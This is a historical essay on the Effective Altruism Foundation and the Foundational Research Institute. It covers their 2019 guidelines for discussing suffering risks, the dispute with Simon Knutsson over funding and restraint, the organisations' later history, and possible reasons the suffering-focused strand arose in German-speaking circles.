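The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) needed researchers at AI companies to read their papers and donors to fund them. Most of these people belonged to the wider effective altruism movement, where many wanted above all to prevent human extinction. EAF and FRI had both endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles, which include a promise to treat people with different values kindly. But in its plans for 2020, which co-director Jonas Vollmer posted in December 2019, EAF reported that people focused on s-risks and people focused on existential risks had hardly worked together until 2018, and that it thought its research had received less attention as a result.

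### Where the two priorities conflict

Much, but not all, AI safety work helps reduce both extinction risk and s-risks. Someone who fears near misses may want developers to avoid certain kinds of alignment research, even if that research makes extinction less likely. Every project that helps humanity survive also preserves the small chance of a terrible future.

Conflict can also arise if readers conclude that the future will contain more suffering than happiness. They might then decide that extinction would be good, and might even try to cause it. EAF's managers thought such an attempt would very probably fail or backfire and leave more suffering than before. They also expected that other effective altruists who came to see suffering reducers as dangerous would exclude them from AI safety work.

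### The guidelines of 2019

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, describe three beliefs that they consider dangerous in combination:

1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. A person should always maximise expected value from their own narrow perspective, even against common sense and the values of most other people.
3. A person should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

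EAF already argued against acting alone in this way. It saw taking ideas seriously as central to effective altruism and did not want to discourage it. It could therefore have the most effect by promoting pessimism about the future less.

Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff in promoting pessimism less. Suppose that of 10,000 readers, half accept the pessimistic view, one in a hundred would act alone on any conclusion, and one in ten takes ideas literally. If these traits are independent, about five readers have all three. If writers promote pessimism less, so that only a quarter of readers accept it, the number falls to two or three. But 2,500 fewer people then hold a belief that may be true, and almost all of them would have been harmless. Promoting pessimism less is still worthwhile if a single violent reader could do enough damage. These writers reason about small probabilities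 in the same way in the rest of their work.

Vollmer and his three co-authors, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus, wrote the first version in March 2019. They encouraged suffering-focused writers to do four things in public, whether on a personal blog or in a scholarly journal:

1. Minimise the chance that readers will contemplate causing extinction, by discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be.
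2. Present suffering-focused views in a balanced way, with some of the best arguments against them.
3. Promote cooperation and compromise.
4. Put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and use them only where they are integral to the point.

They suggested that writers imagine their least sophisticated reader before publishing, and share riskier texts privately among researchers. They also wanted people to tell Vollmer about anyone advocating serious violence in the name of doing good. They did not ask anyone to lie, and if a writer could find no way to reconcile honesty with cooperation, honesty was to come first.

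In response, Nick Beckstead wrote a companion text for the other side, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019). He was then the programme officer for effective altruism at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The text lists five organisations, including Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and CEA, as endorsing its recommendations, along with Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman.

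| Subject | Vollmer and colleagues, for suffering-focused writers | Beckstead, for writers on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| The long-term future | Avoid mentioning how it could be bad overall | Acknowledge that it could contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
| Moral assumptions | Include some of the best opposing arguments and, where appropriate, mention how widely effective altruists accept them | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as the high value of creating many happy generations |
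| S-risks | Write about practical ways to reduce them | Mention ways to reduce them, if the audience is receptive |
| Extremism | Promote cooperation and compromise | Bring up moral uncertainty and the dangers of acting alone |
| Conflict with honesty | Honesty comes first | Truth comes first |

Beckstead put the advice on s-risks in bold because it was especially important to EAF. He advised writers to mention s-risks only if they were comfortable with the subject and thought doing so would help, and to follow EAF's guidelines when they did.

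Both sides had to say things they would otherwise have left out, but only the suffering-focused writers had to hold back a conclusion. Beckstead did not ask anyone to stop writing that the future could be astronomically good. Vollmer and his colleagues noted that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expected, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future would be very positive. These researchers could easily comply with EAF's request. The request mainly constrained the minority who thought that the future would be bad overall or that no amount of happiness could make up for the suffering in it.

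### Knutsson's objections

Simon Knutsson, the philosopher who had defended negative utilitarianism against Ord, belonged to this minority. He had worked at FRI and was a doctoral student in Stockholm when Torges, EAF's other co-director, sent him both texts on 18 July 2019. Eleven days later, Knutsson proposed that FRI remove him from its website, which it did. In October, he published an essay accusing EAF and its partners of using money and connections to keep certain ideas about ethics out of public debate.

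Knutsson pointed out that EAF's reading suggestions included Beckstead's dissertation, in which Beckstead argues that the value of the far future is overwhelmingly important, and texts by several of the people who had endorsed Beckstead's recommendations. A suffering-focused philosopher who followed the suggestions would be sending readers to opposing views. Knutsson saw this as part of an older pattern. For example, a CEA syllabus for university teachers listed seven texts on the far future, and he found that none defended a pessimistic view such as Christoph Fehige's.

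Knutsson also described what he saw as attempts to influence particular texts. Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The world destruction argument*, which a journal had already accepted, and dropped the matter when Knutsson refused. Torges also contacted a philosophy professor who planned to argue in a seminar that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges had told the professor, and thought a warning about extremists would have been fine. Vollmer told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from posting about Knutsson's argument online if the post had used the phrase "world destruction". Torges and Vollmer seem to have made suggestions rather than threats, but a young academic will not easily feel free to ignore suggestions from people who hand out grants. Knutsson said he was also told,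 in effect, that he would probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

Knutsson did not believe that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Total utilitarianism also implies that killing everyone could be right if happier beings replaced them, yet nobody was asking utilitarians to write less about the value of the future. The difference in treatment is smaller than Knutsson suggests, because Beckstead did recommend that utilitarians push back against extremism, and both texts contain the same condemnation of violence. There is a practical reason for the difference, since a lone attacker can destroy far more easily than he can replace what he destroys, but it is still hard to justify entirely by the risk of violence. Knutsson's suspicion that Beckstead wanted to promote his own moral views is speculation about motives.

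Knutsson also wrote that some years earlier Gloor and MacAskill had discussed a compromise under which effective altruists would count suffering as perhaps two or three times as important as happiness. He was not sure of the figure and did not know whether they had agreed on anything.

### The link to the grant

Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years in the same month that Torges sent out the guidelines. Beckstead was one of the two officers who investigated the grant. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines, and he asked both organisations whether this was true. By his account, Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its public description of the grant, and Torges said in a separate exchange that he could not share further information.

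*Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), the public description of the grant, says that Open Philanthropy's staff had felt "ambivalent" about EAF because work that is both speculative and focused on suffering could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". EAF wrote in its plans for 2020 that it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example.

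Nobody has published evidence that the funding carried a formal condition. But the funder paid for a change of emphasis, and the recipient linked its guidelines to the funding, so it is reasonable to conclude that both were part of the same arrangement. Funders often pay for the kind of work they prefer, which is not improper. Knutsson's complaint is strongest about EAF's attempt to extend the arrangement to academics who had received none of the money and could not have known about it.

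EAF was probably not desperate for the grant. Half a million dollars a year was about half of its 2020 budget of $994,000, but it had reserves of $1,305,000 in November 2019, although these may already have included part of the grant. It was also getting benefits other than money. Torges told Knutsson that EAF had been able to comment on important articles by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. In May 2019, 21 researchers from groups including DeepMind, OpenAI and Bostrom's institute attended an EAF workshop near San Francisco called "Preventing disvalue from AI", some at Beckstead's invitation. On average, they rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing.

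### Vollmer's replies

EAF published both texts in December 2019. It admitted that it should have published them sooner and that it had not asked for feedback systematically enough, which had left some people in its network dissatisfied.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans argued that the exchange was lopsided. Anyone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight already has a reason to care about s-risks, so mentioning these risks is hardly a concession. But suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views, and people who thought it important to spread those views might reasonably see the arrangement as a loss.

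Vollmer answered that the two texts contained fairly similar requests and that writers could represent their own views honestly under both. He thought suffering-focused ethics would convince more effective altruists if its defenders wrote with nuance and if research on s-risks was better established. He said EAF's earlier essays on ethics had not drawn much engagement, while its recent workshops and drafts had. Most of the people EAF consulted had been in favour of the guidelines, which EAF would review at the end of 2020 and drop if necessary.

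The reader accepted most of this but asked where the limits were, and whether someone could still argue against working on extinction risk. Vollmer answered, "sure, that seems fine". He was more hesitant about people advocating voluntary human extinction, which he thought might inspire riskier writing, depending on the framing.

His argument about persuasion is plausible for an organisation that aims to reduce s-risks. EAF had already moved from moral advocacy towards research, partly because of feedback from other effective altruists, and regarded the research as more pressing anyway. But the argument does not help a philosopher like Knutsson, who wants to know whether the pessimistic view is correct and needs other people to discuss it publicly.

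The commenter wondered whether it might be best to have two organisations, with EAF working on s-risks and another group making the case for suffering-focused ethics. Something like this happened in 2020, when Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. The center also studies s-risks, so its work overlaps with EAF's, but Vinding published a book defending suffering-focused ethics that year, and the center has continued to argue for such views openly. The split does not seem to have been hostile, since Baumann had commented on a draft of EAF's plans for 2020.

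### Funders after 2017

According to the EA Forum, EAF had received nearly $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy and $30,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by July 2022. The larger figure is a misleading measure of support for work on s-risks.

| Grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, July 2019 | $1,000,000 | EAF's research and general operations |
| Open Philanthropy, April 2020 | $15,358 | Research on European development aid policy |
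| Open Philanthropy, October 2020 | $375,000 | Research and advocacy on European development aid policy |
| Open Philanthropy, January 2022 | $697,268 | Research and advocacy on European development aid policy |
| Open Philanthropy, April 2022 | $200,000 | Biosecurity policy in Europe |

These grants add up to $2,287,626. Less than half was for EAF's own research and operations. A slightly larger share went to development aid policy, a field in which EAF had shown its ability through its ballot initiative in Zurich.

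The Effective Altruism Foundation names two other institutional funders, without giving amounts. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The other is the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss grant-maker later renamed Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic Ventures. In 2021 the Center committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate. That is 15 times what Open Philanthropy gave for EAF's own work. Cooperation between AIs had been central to Clifton's research agenda. It is a good example of the shared objectives that Open Philanthropy wanted, because people can support it whether they worry more about extinction or about suffering. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since helped to fund CLR's research on spite, together with the Foresight Institute.

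At the end of 2019, EAF was short of people more than money. Its grant-making fund had awarded six grants worth $221,306 that year and still held about $600,000, partly because EAF had failed to hire someone to assess applications. EAF tried to raise another $185,000 for its own budget, but advised people to give elsewhere unless they cared about the long-term future, thought s-risks especially bad, likely or neglected, and trusted EAF's priorities. Trusting those priorities might mean seeing at least a 5–10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

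### From Berlin to London

EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London in 2019. It expected to attract and keep staff more easily there and to work with researchers in London and Oxford. Its staff had also studied what made research groups successful, and concluded that they needed to work closer together and lacked an experienced research leader. They hoped Clifton, a part-time researcher who was finishing a doctorate in statistics, would take on that role in mid-2020.

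The move was expensive for a team of six. EAF lost its free office space in Berlin, and living costs were much higher in London. Some people in its network opposed the decision and thought EAF had not considered it carefully. EAF blamed that impression on its own poor communication.

By then EAF was giving up most of its work in the German-speaking countries. It had handed community building to CEA and local groups in 2018. In August 2019 it realised that it could have done more to smooth the handover of national coordination in Germany, and it put more resources into this in the second half of the year. CEA and a German effective altruism network now do this work. EAF's advisory board of seven professors, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, lasted from December 2018 until March 2020, the month FRI became CLR.

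The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) also wanted to give up the service that allowed German, Swiss and Dutch donors to deduct gifts to foreign charities. In 2018 EAF passed on $2,494,210 through the service, but estimated that donors would have given all but $400,000 of this anyway. After expenses and opportunity costs, the net gain was $57,851. EAF ended the service in late 2021.

Giving up poker fundraising would have been harder to justify on these grounds. EAF estimated that the project's net gain for charities in 2018 was $4,941,930, about five times EAF's own budget for 2020, and roughly a third of the money raised went to organisations concerned with the long-term future. EAF decided to keep the project going but not to expand it, because it was difficult to scale and did not directly serve the new priorities. EAF put work on s-risks ahead of moving as much money as possible to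 good causes because it believed that s-risks were more important and that hardly anyone else would work on them.

The legal changes followed more slowly. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. In 2022, supporting CLR was still the largest programme of the Basel-based Effective Altruism Foundation, which continued to collect donations on CLR's behalf. The foundation went into liquidation in December 2024. On its website, it now describes itself as no longer active and encourages visitors to support CLR instead. Some of its leaders had already moved into the wider movement. Vollmer, who once ran CLR, later ran Effective Altruism Funds and helped set up a scholarship programme for exceptional students.

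### CLR in 2025 and 2026

Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in January 2025. Tristan Cook succeeded him as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director. Taylor left that August, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research. Other staff also left in 2024 and 2025, and CLR reported that it had put most of its community building aside as a result.

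CLR kept its summer research fellowship, which received more applications than ever in 2025. It accepted only four fellows, so that each would get good mentoring, and hired one of them, Daniel Tan, for its work on model personas. Fellowships like this are an important source of staff for a group with such unusual interests. The loss of community building could therefore hurt CLR later, even if its research continues to go well.

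For 2026, CLR planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one researcher for strategic readiness and a community coordinator. The coordinator would look for promising researchers and keep in touch with supporters who have connections at AI companies. CLR asked donors for $400,000 to fund these positions and computing, and to maintain 12 months of reserves. In 2019, EAF had aimed for at least 18 months. Even with three to five new people, CLR would be much smaller than the safety teams of the companies it hopes to advise.

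## Why this strand arose in the German-speaking scene

When EAF moved to London in 2019, most of the remaining German-speaking movement did not share its focus on suffering. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism in German* lists 16 posts from July 2019 to February 2026. None of their titles mentions suffering or s-risks. The topics include a new national network, careers in German politics, biological risks, the translation of "longtermism" and whether it is OK to eat meat. Titles are rough evidence, but people who put suffering first would probably have used the word at least once. In Switzerland, EA Geneva shared some of its early history with EAF but soon diverged from it. It later merged with the Zurich group, and their joint association supports projects on AI safety, biosecurity and alternative proteins.

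Speaking German or living in Switzerland is therefore not enough to make effective altruists put suffering first. To explain why this strand arose, we need to identify what was special about one circle of people in the early 2010s. The table lists five possible explanations, ranked by support, with the evidence we should expect if each is true. More than one may be true.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
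|---|---|
| A few founders held the view, and newcomers learned it from them | The view spreads through contact with particular people, and groups without them do not share it |
| Distance from Oxford and California, and separate donors, let a minority view become the local norm | The leaders use money they control to support the view, and soften it when they need outside funders |
| The movement grew out of secular humanism and animal ethics | Other branches of the same humanist foundation move in the same direction |
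| German-language philosophy supplied the ideas | The founders cite these philosophers and read them before forming their views |
| Cultural pessimism or the memory of the twentieth century made people receptive | The view is more common among German speakers in general, and the founders refer to that history |

### Founders and newcomers

Tobias Baumann writes that he encountered the arguments for prioritizing the reduction of suffering "from the start" because he was involved with EAF and FRI. They resonated with him intuitively, though he does not really know why. He cannot name a decisive argument, but his views draw on *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, by Gloor and Mannino, and on texts by Tomasik, Knutsson and Vinding. Gloor and Mannino belonged to the Swiss circle, while Tomasik is American, Knutsson Swedish and Vinding Danish.

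Baumann's account fits the idea that newcomers learned the view from the founders, but it also suggests that he was already receptive to it. A view can become more common in a group because people who dislike it leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 10 of every 100 newcomers to any effective altruist group find suffering-focused ethics convincing. If a suffering-focused group keeps eight of these 10 but only 18 of the other 90, then eight of the 26 who stay, almost a third, will hold the view. Baumann notes that there is little research on what makes people suffering-focused.

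Jacy Reese Anthis, who joined EAF in 2016, had also thought about ethics for years before he encountered the group. At 12, he decided that the best action is the one that spreads the most happiness. A few years later, in rural Texas, he typed some of these words into a search engine and discovered utilitarianism. He became interested in Buddhist ideas about reducing suffering, and once asked other utilitarians online whether teaching Buddhism would do more good than teaching utilitarianism.

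Jonathan Leighton took another route. He studied at Harvard and Basel and later worked in the pharmaceutical and fragrance industries, according to GBS Schweiz's *Jonathan Leighton*. In GBS Schweiz's *The ethics of impact* (2015), first published on a Huffington Post blog, he recalls being increasingly drawn to the question of why there is so much suffering. He argues that if we would do anything to avoid certain experiences ourselves, society should do its best to spare others from them, and that this is more urgent than economic growth. He says he worked this out while writing a book, so his view did not come from the Basel group, though the group gave him an audience.

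Mannino, Gloor, Vollmer and Caviola do not seem to have published similar accounts, so their reasons have to be inferred from documents. Gloor's acknowledgement in *Tranquilism* dates his discussions with Mannino to 2011, two years before FRI existed. Tomasik had started even earlier and, according to Timelines, renamed his website from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008. So at least three people who shaped FRI's thinking were already working on the subject when it opened.

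The group said much less about putting suffering first in its early publicity for effective altruism. Caviola's 2012 talk in St. Gallen focused on rationality and careers. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's page about the joint project with GBS Switzerland recommends charities for people and animals and mentions neither negative utilitarianism nor AI. Someone who came for advice on donations would probably have heard the case for prioritizing suffering only later, from members of the group, as we would expect if the view spread by personal contact.

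Mannino also kept his interest in the subject after he left EAF, so his convictions evidently did not depend on his job. He now co-hosts Audible's *Suffering and Social Change*, a podcast on the causes of severe suffering and what people can do about it.

This explanation has the most support, but it doesn't explain why the founders held the view. There were so few of them that it may have been luck. Suppose one early effective altruist in twenty put suffering first. About one in seven founding teams of three would then include at least one such person by chance, and a persuasive one might win over the other two. Effective altruist groups were starting in many cities, so it would be surprising if none had come to focus on suffering. We would then only need to explain what allowed the Basel group to grow.

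### Separate money and distance

A suffering-focused founder in Oxford would have had to persuade colleagues who mostly disagreed. Tomasik was in a similar position online. Anthis names 16 people who were active on the utilitarian forum Felicifia and stayed in the movement after 2012. They include Tomasik, MacAskill and Ord, but none of the four Swiss. Tomasik kept his view among them, which shows that an individual could hold it without being isolated from Oxford. But he found an organisation to back it only when he began working with the people in Basel.

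The German-speaking groups had money that nobody in Oxford or California controlled. In 2013, almost all of it came from individual donors. In 2016, most earmarked donations went to animal work or poker fundraising, but the board gave half of the unrestricted donations to FRI. Donors mostly did not ask for research on future suffering, but their unrestricted gifts let leaders who believed in it fund it. If the work had depended on a single grant, a committee that found the subject too speculative could have stopped it by refusing the application.

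In 2019, EAF accepted Open Philanthropy's grant and asked suffering-focused writers for restraint, but its staff kept working to reduce s-risks. This was close to an experiment on the effect of losing some independence. The loss changed how the group expressed its view in public more than it changed the view itself, but EAF had other reasons to write more cautiously, including its fear that some readers might act violently.

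Later groups had less independence from the start. By 2024, Open Philanthropy's team for global catastrophic risks provided 80 to 90% of the money in two of the movement's main programmes for local groups. Organisers who depended on these programmes had a reason to talk about extinction and pandemics. But the later groups also had different founders, so it is impossible to determine from their example whether funding or founders mattered more.

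In a 2015 talk on moral progress, Caviola argued that people tend to support causes their own group already accepts, because doing so requires little of them. He was explaining why morality improves unevenly, but the same mechanism would work inside his own circle. Among Mannino's and Gloor's friends, a student could easily have said that preventing torture matters more than filling galaxies with happy people, a claim that would have needed a long defense in most places.

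Distance from Oxford and California explains little on its own, since nearly every effective altruist group was far from both. The Swiss were also not very isolated. They joined an international student network, read GiveWell's research and launched their poker project in Las Vegas. Separate donors help explain how the founders' view could become the group's official priority, but not why the group had founders with that view.

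### Secular humanism and animal ethics

The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, a humanist foundation in Germany, campaigned for animals before it took up effective altruism. According to its annual report, the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2011*, it awarded a 10,000-euro ethics prize in June 2011 to Peter Singer and Paola Cavalieri, the founders of the Great Ape Project. The foundation argued that basic rights for apes follow from humanism, because if humans are products of evolution like other organisms, and not the crown of creation, they should treat other animals more responsibly, especially their closest relatives.

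Disability groups protested against honouring Singer, whom they considered hostile to disabled people, and the federal commissioner for disability affairs tried to prevent the ceremony. Singer had already faced a campaign against him in Germany in the early 1990s. The foundation was one of the few German-speaking organisations that openly took his side. This made it an obvious place for his young admirers to go, and may be how the Swiss founders ended up there.

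People around the foundation also believed that any being that can feel deserves moral consideration. The University of Fribourg's *Sentience Politics* (2015) announces a talk in which Mannino, speaking for the foundation, would explain why he campaigned for "all sentient beings". German philosophers call this view *Pathozentrismus*, after the Greek word for suffering. The term is common enough that Scheuer (2018) wrote a dissertation, *Empfindungsfähigkeit und moralischer Status*, criticising the view.

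Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the foundation's advisory board in 2011, takes the test literally. In *Leiden, Mitgefühl, Selbstachtung* (2021), he writes that he was an enthusiastic angler as a boy and has been a vegetarian for ethical reasons for more than 40 years. He is now more than sorry for what he did to hundreds of fish, but if scientists could prove beyond doubt that fish have no inner perspective and no conscious sense of self, he would go fishing again at once and happily eat grilled tuna with Indonesian peanut sauce.

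People who think this way easily extend their concern to software that can suffer, so this background helps explain why the group took digital minds seriously. It does not explain why they put suffering first, because the ability to feel determines who counts but not how much their happiness counts. On its page about effective altruism, the foundation defines sentience as the ability to feel "Glück und Schmerz, Freude und Leid" (happiness and pain, joy and suffering). Singer himself disagrees with the Swiss about putting suffering first. Gloor cites a book by Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek for the view that happiness and suffering may be strongly symmetrical.

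The foundation's other branches provide a better test, and none of them is known to have founded anything like FRI. The foundation had 24 regional groups by the end of 2011, and they mostly organised lectures and readings critical of religion. In Mainz, about 30 students followed a call to leave the church together at a "Kirchenaustrittsparty". The foundation's largest event that year was a protest by about 15,000 people against the Pope's visit to Berlin. One of its advisers, Bernulf Kanitscheider, gave talks to two of the groups in praise of hedonism, which fits poorly with doubts that pleasure has value.

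Swiss law may have made animal ethics a more familiar subject. According to *Ethik im Ausserhumanbereich*, a volume from the federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology (EKAH), the Swiss voted in May 1992 to put the "dignity of the creature" in their constitution, in an article on genetic engineering. But the article covers plants as well as animals, so this dignity cannot depend on the ability to suffer. The article also cannot by itself explain why only a few Swiss citizens came to worry about astronomical suffering, since it applied to all of them.

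The group's origins in secular humanism and animal ethics are well documented. They explain whom its members cared about and why the organisation started in a Basel chapter. If its founders had not also weighed suffering more heavily than happiness, the same setting would probably have produced an ordinary effective altruist group with a strong interest in animals.

### Schopenhauer, Popper, Fehige and Metzinger

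Some German-speaking philosophers expressed views similar to the founders'. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century pessimist, thought that pleasure is only the end of a want, which is close to Gloor's claim that pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings. But Gloor credits Buddhism and Epicurus, and Schopenhauer also admired Buddhism, so the two may have drawn on the same source.

Popper came from Vienna, but he wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in English while in exile in New Zealand, and his remarks on suffering are in its notes. Fricke, writing in German in 2002, says that negative utilitarianism, the theory that grew out of those remarks, had only modest success and that accounts of utilitarianism often relegate it to the footnotes again. He quotes Popper in English and discusses mostly English-speaking critics. A German-speaking philosopher thus had to study the theory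 largely in English, which is some reason to doubt that it was a German tradition.

The Swiss founders could still have encountered these ideas through people. In 2011 the foundation's advisory board included Hans Albert, the leading German follower of Popper, and the philosopher Ulla Wessels. Wessels and Christoph Fehige had edited the 1998 collection in which Fehige set out his view that a satisfied desire is no better than one that never arose. Metzinger had proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism" in 2003. He and Wessels both appeared on the Swiss television programme *Sternstunde Philosophie* in 2011, the year Gloor and Mannino's discussions began. None of this shows that the founders did pick up the ideas this way.

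The record of what they cited begins later. In August 2017, Metzinger published a thought experiment about a superhuman AI that people built to advise them on ethics. The AI concludes that lives like ours contain more bad than good, and that the kindest choice would be to create no more of them. Most people reject this conclusion, which Metzinger attributes to "existence bias".

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor calls existence bias "a concept with substantial merit" but objects that Metzinger looks only at experiences and leaves out people's goals in life. He also doubts that there is a single correct way to teach ethics to an AI. If its makers do not know exactly what they mean by "ethics", he argues, the AI cannot find out for them. He quotes Tomasik, who compared expecting this of an AI to expecting mathematics to solve ethics: "garbage in, garbage out".

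Gloor then describes a future that he thinks people with many different values could support, with comparatively little suffering and safeguards in case something went wrong. He writes that the need for broad support most probably rules out a general end to procreation. He is also willing to accept some suffering in an otherwise excellent future, and compares people who complain about small traces of it to a spoiled child who dislikes the colour of a new car. By 2017, Gloor knew Metzinger's work and partly agreed with it, but he used an American colleague's argument against it. No known document shows what he or Mannino had read by 2011, so nobody can say whether German-language philosophers shaped their views or confirmed them afterwards.

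Comparisons with other countries weaken the case further. The British philosopher David Pearce had argued for abolishing suffering long before FRI existed, and Magnus Vinding dedicated his 2018 book *Effective Altruism* to him. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) appeared in Copenhagen. Knutsson and Vinding find similar views in Mahayana Buddhism, where the eighth-century philosopher Shantideva urged people to "dispel the pains of all". Ord, who worked at Oxford, had friends in the movement who were negative utilitarians.

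At least one text was also translated from English into German: Tomasik's website links to a German version of his *Interview about Ethics and Effective Altruism* (2016). People who read both languages could learn from both traditions. But Tomasik, Pearce and Vinding reached similar conclusions without growing up in the German-speaking world, so German-language philosophy can at most have made the view a little easier to find.

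### Pessimism and the memory of the twentieth century

The history of the German-speaking countries probably does not explain why a concern with the worst possible futures arose there. If it did, the strand would more likely have started in Germany or Austria than in Switzerland, which stayed neutral in both world wars. The German groups that started after 2018 should also have shared the concern, since their members grew up with the same history.

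Althaus and Baumann, from the founders' circle, wrote about dictators in 2020, seven years after FRI began. They used Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who ruled three different countries, to analyse one particular risk, the harm that malevolent leaders can do. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* and *Tranquilism* argue from population ethics and the psychology of craving, which have no special connection to German history.

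The memory of dictatorship could just as easily turn people against such a view. Socrethics, a website about negative utilitarianism, describes philosophers who see a totalitarian potential in the theory because it seems to permit destroying the world. They therefore add human rights as a limit on what anyone may do to reduce suffering. A German who had learned at school to distrust people with grand plans for humanity might reject the theory for the same reason. Since the memory of dictatorship could lead people either to accept the theory or to reject it, it does little to explain why this strand arose in the German-speaking scene.

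Evidence for a general cultural pessimism is no better. Fricke notes that pessimists in every era have thought it wrong to bring children into the world, but he doubts that many people would ever agree. The Zurich ethicist Stefan Riedener has promised to give 10% of his income to charity for life. Interviewed by Gull and Nickl in *Doing Good Effectively*, he includes "allowing future generations to be born" in what doing good means. One ethicist does not represent a country, but his example shows that a Swiss philosopher can take giving just as seriously and still regard new lives as good. Even Mannino's podcast, which is all about severe suffering, is meant to "stare into the abyss—and emerge with hope".

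Caviola and colleagues found that American participants, too, gave suffering more weight than happiness on average. Researchers would have to ask people in Zurich, Berlin and Vienna the same questions to show that German speakers are different. Nobody has done so yet, so this explanation is based on little more than a stereotype.

### The Effective Altruism Surveys

The movement regularly surveys its members, but even figures by country do not settle which of these explanations is right, because the surveys ask mainly which causes people support. *EA Survey*, a post on the results for 2022 and a supplement from 2023, puts global poverty and AI risk at the top, closely followed by biosecurity. A person who fears extinction and a person who fears astronomical suffering can both give AI risk the highest rating, so even a large difference between countries would be weak evidence of a difference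 in moral views.

The 2022 survey included new questions about the ideas behind people's choice of causes. The supplement also included a question about whether people would have become involved if effective altruism had supported different causes. This question is more relevant here because it separates people who came for a cause from people who adopted one after joining. But respondents in 2023 were looking back, and people often misremember their past beliefs as the same as their current ones.

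The small number of respondents is another problem. According to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, the 2024 survey had about 1,850 respondents. If 3% of them lived in Switzerland, that would be about 55 people. If 20% of those 55 said that suffering matters most, the true share among Swiss effective altruists could easily be anywhere between 10% and 30%, even if the respondents were a random sample, which they are not.

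The surveys also sample the wrong people. The founders formed their views by about 2011, and most of their closest colleagues had joined by 2015. A survey from 2019 or later misses anyone who had already left the movement and includes many who never met the founders. In 2022, almost twice as many respondents lived in Switzerland as came from there, and Swiss organisers estimate that more than 80% of their community is international. An average for Switzerland would therefore mostly describe people who grew up elsewhere.
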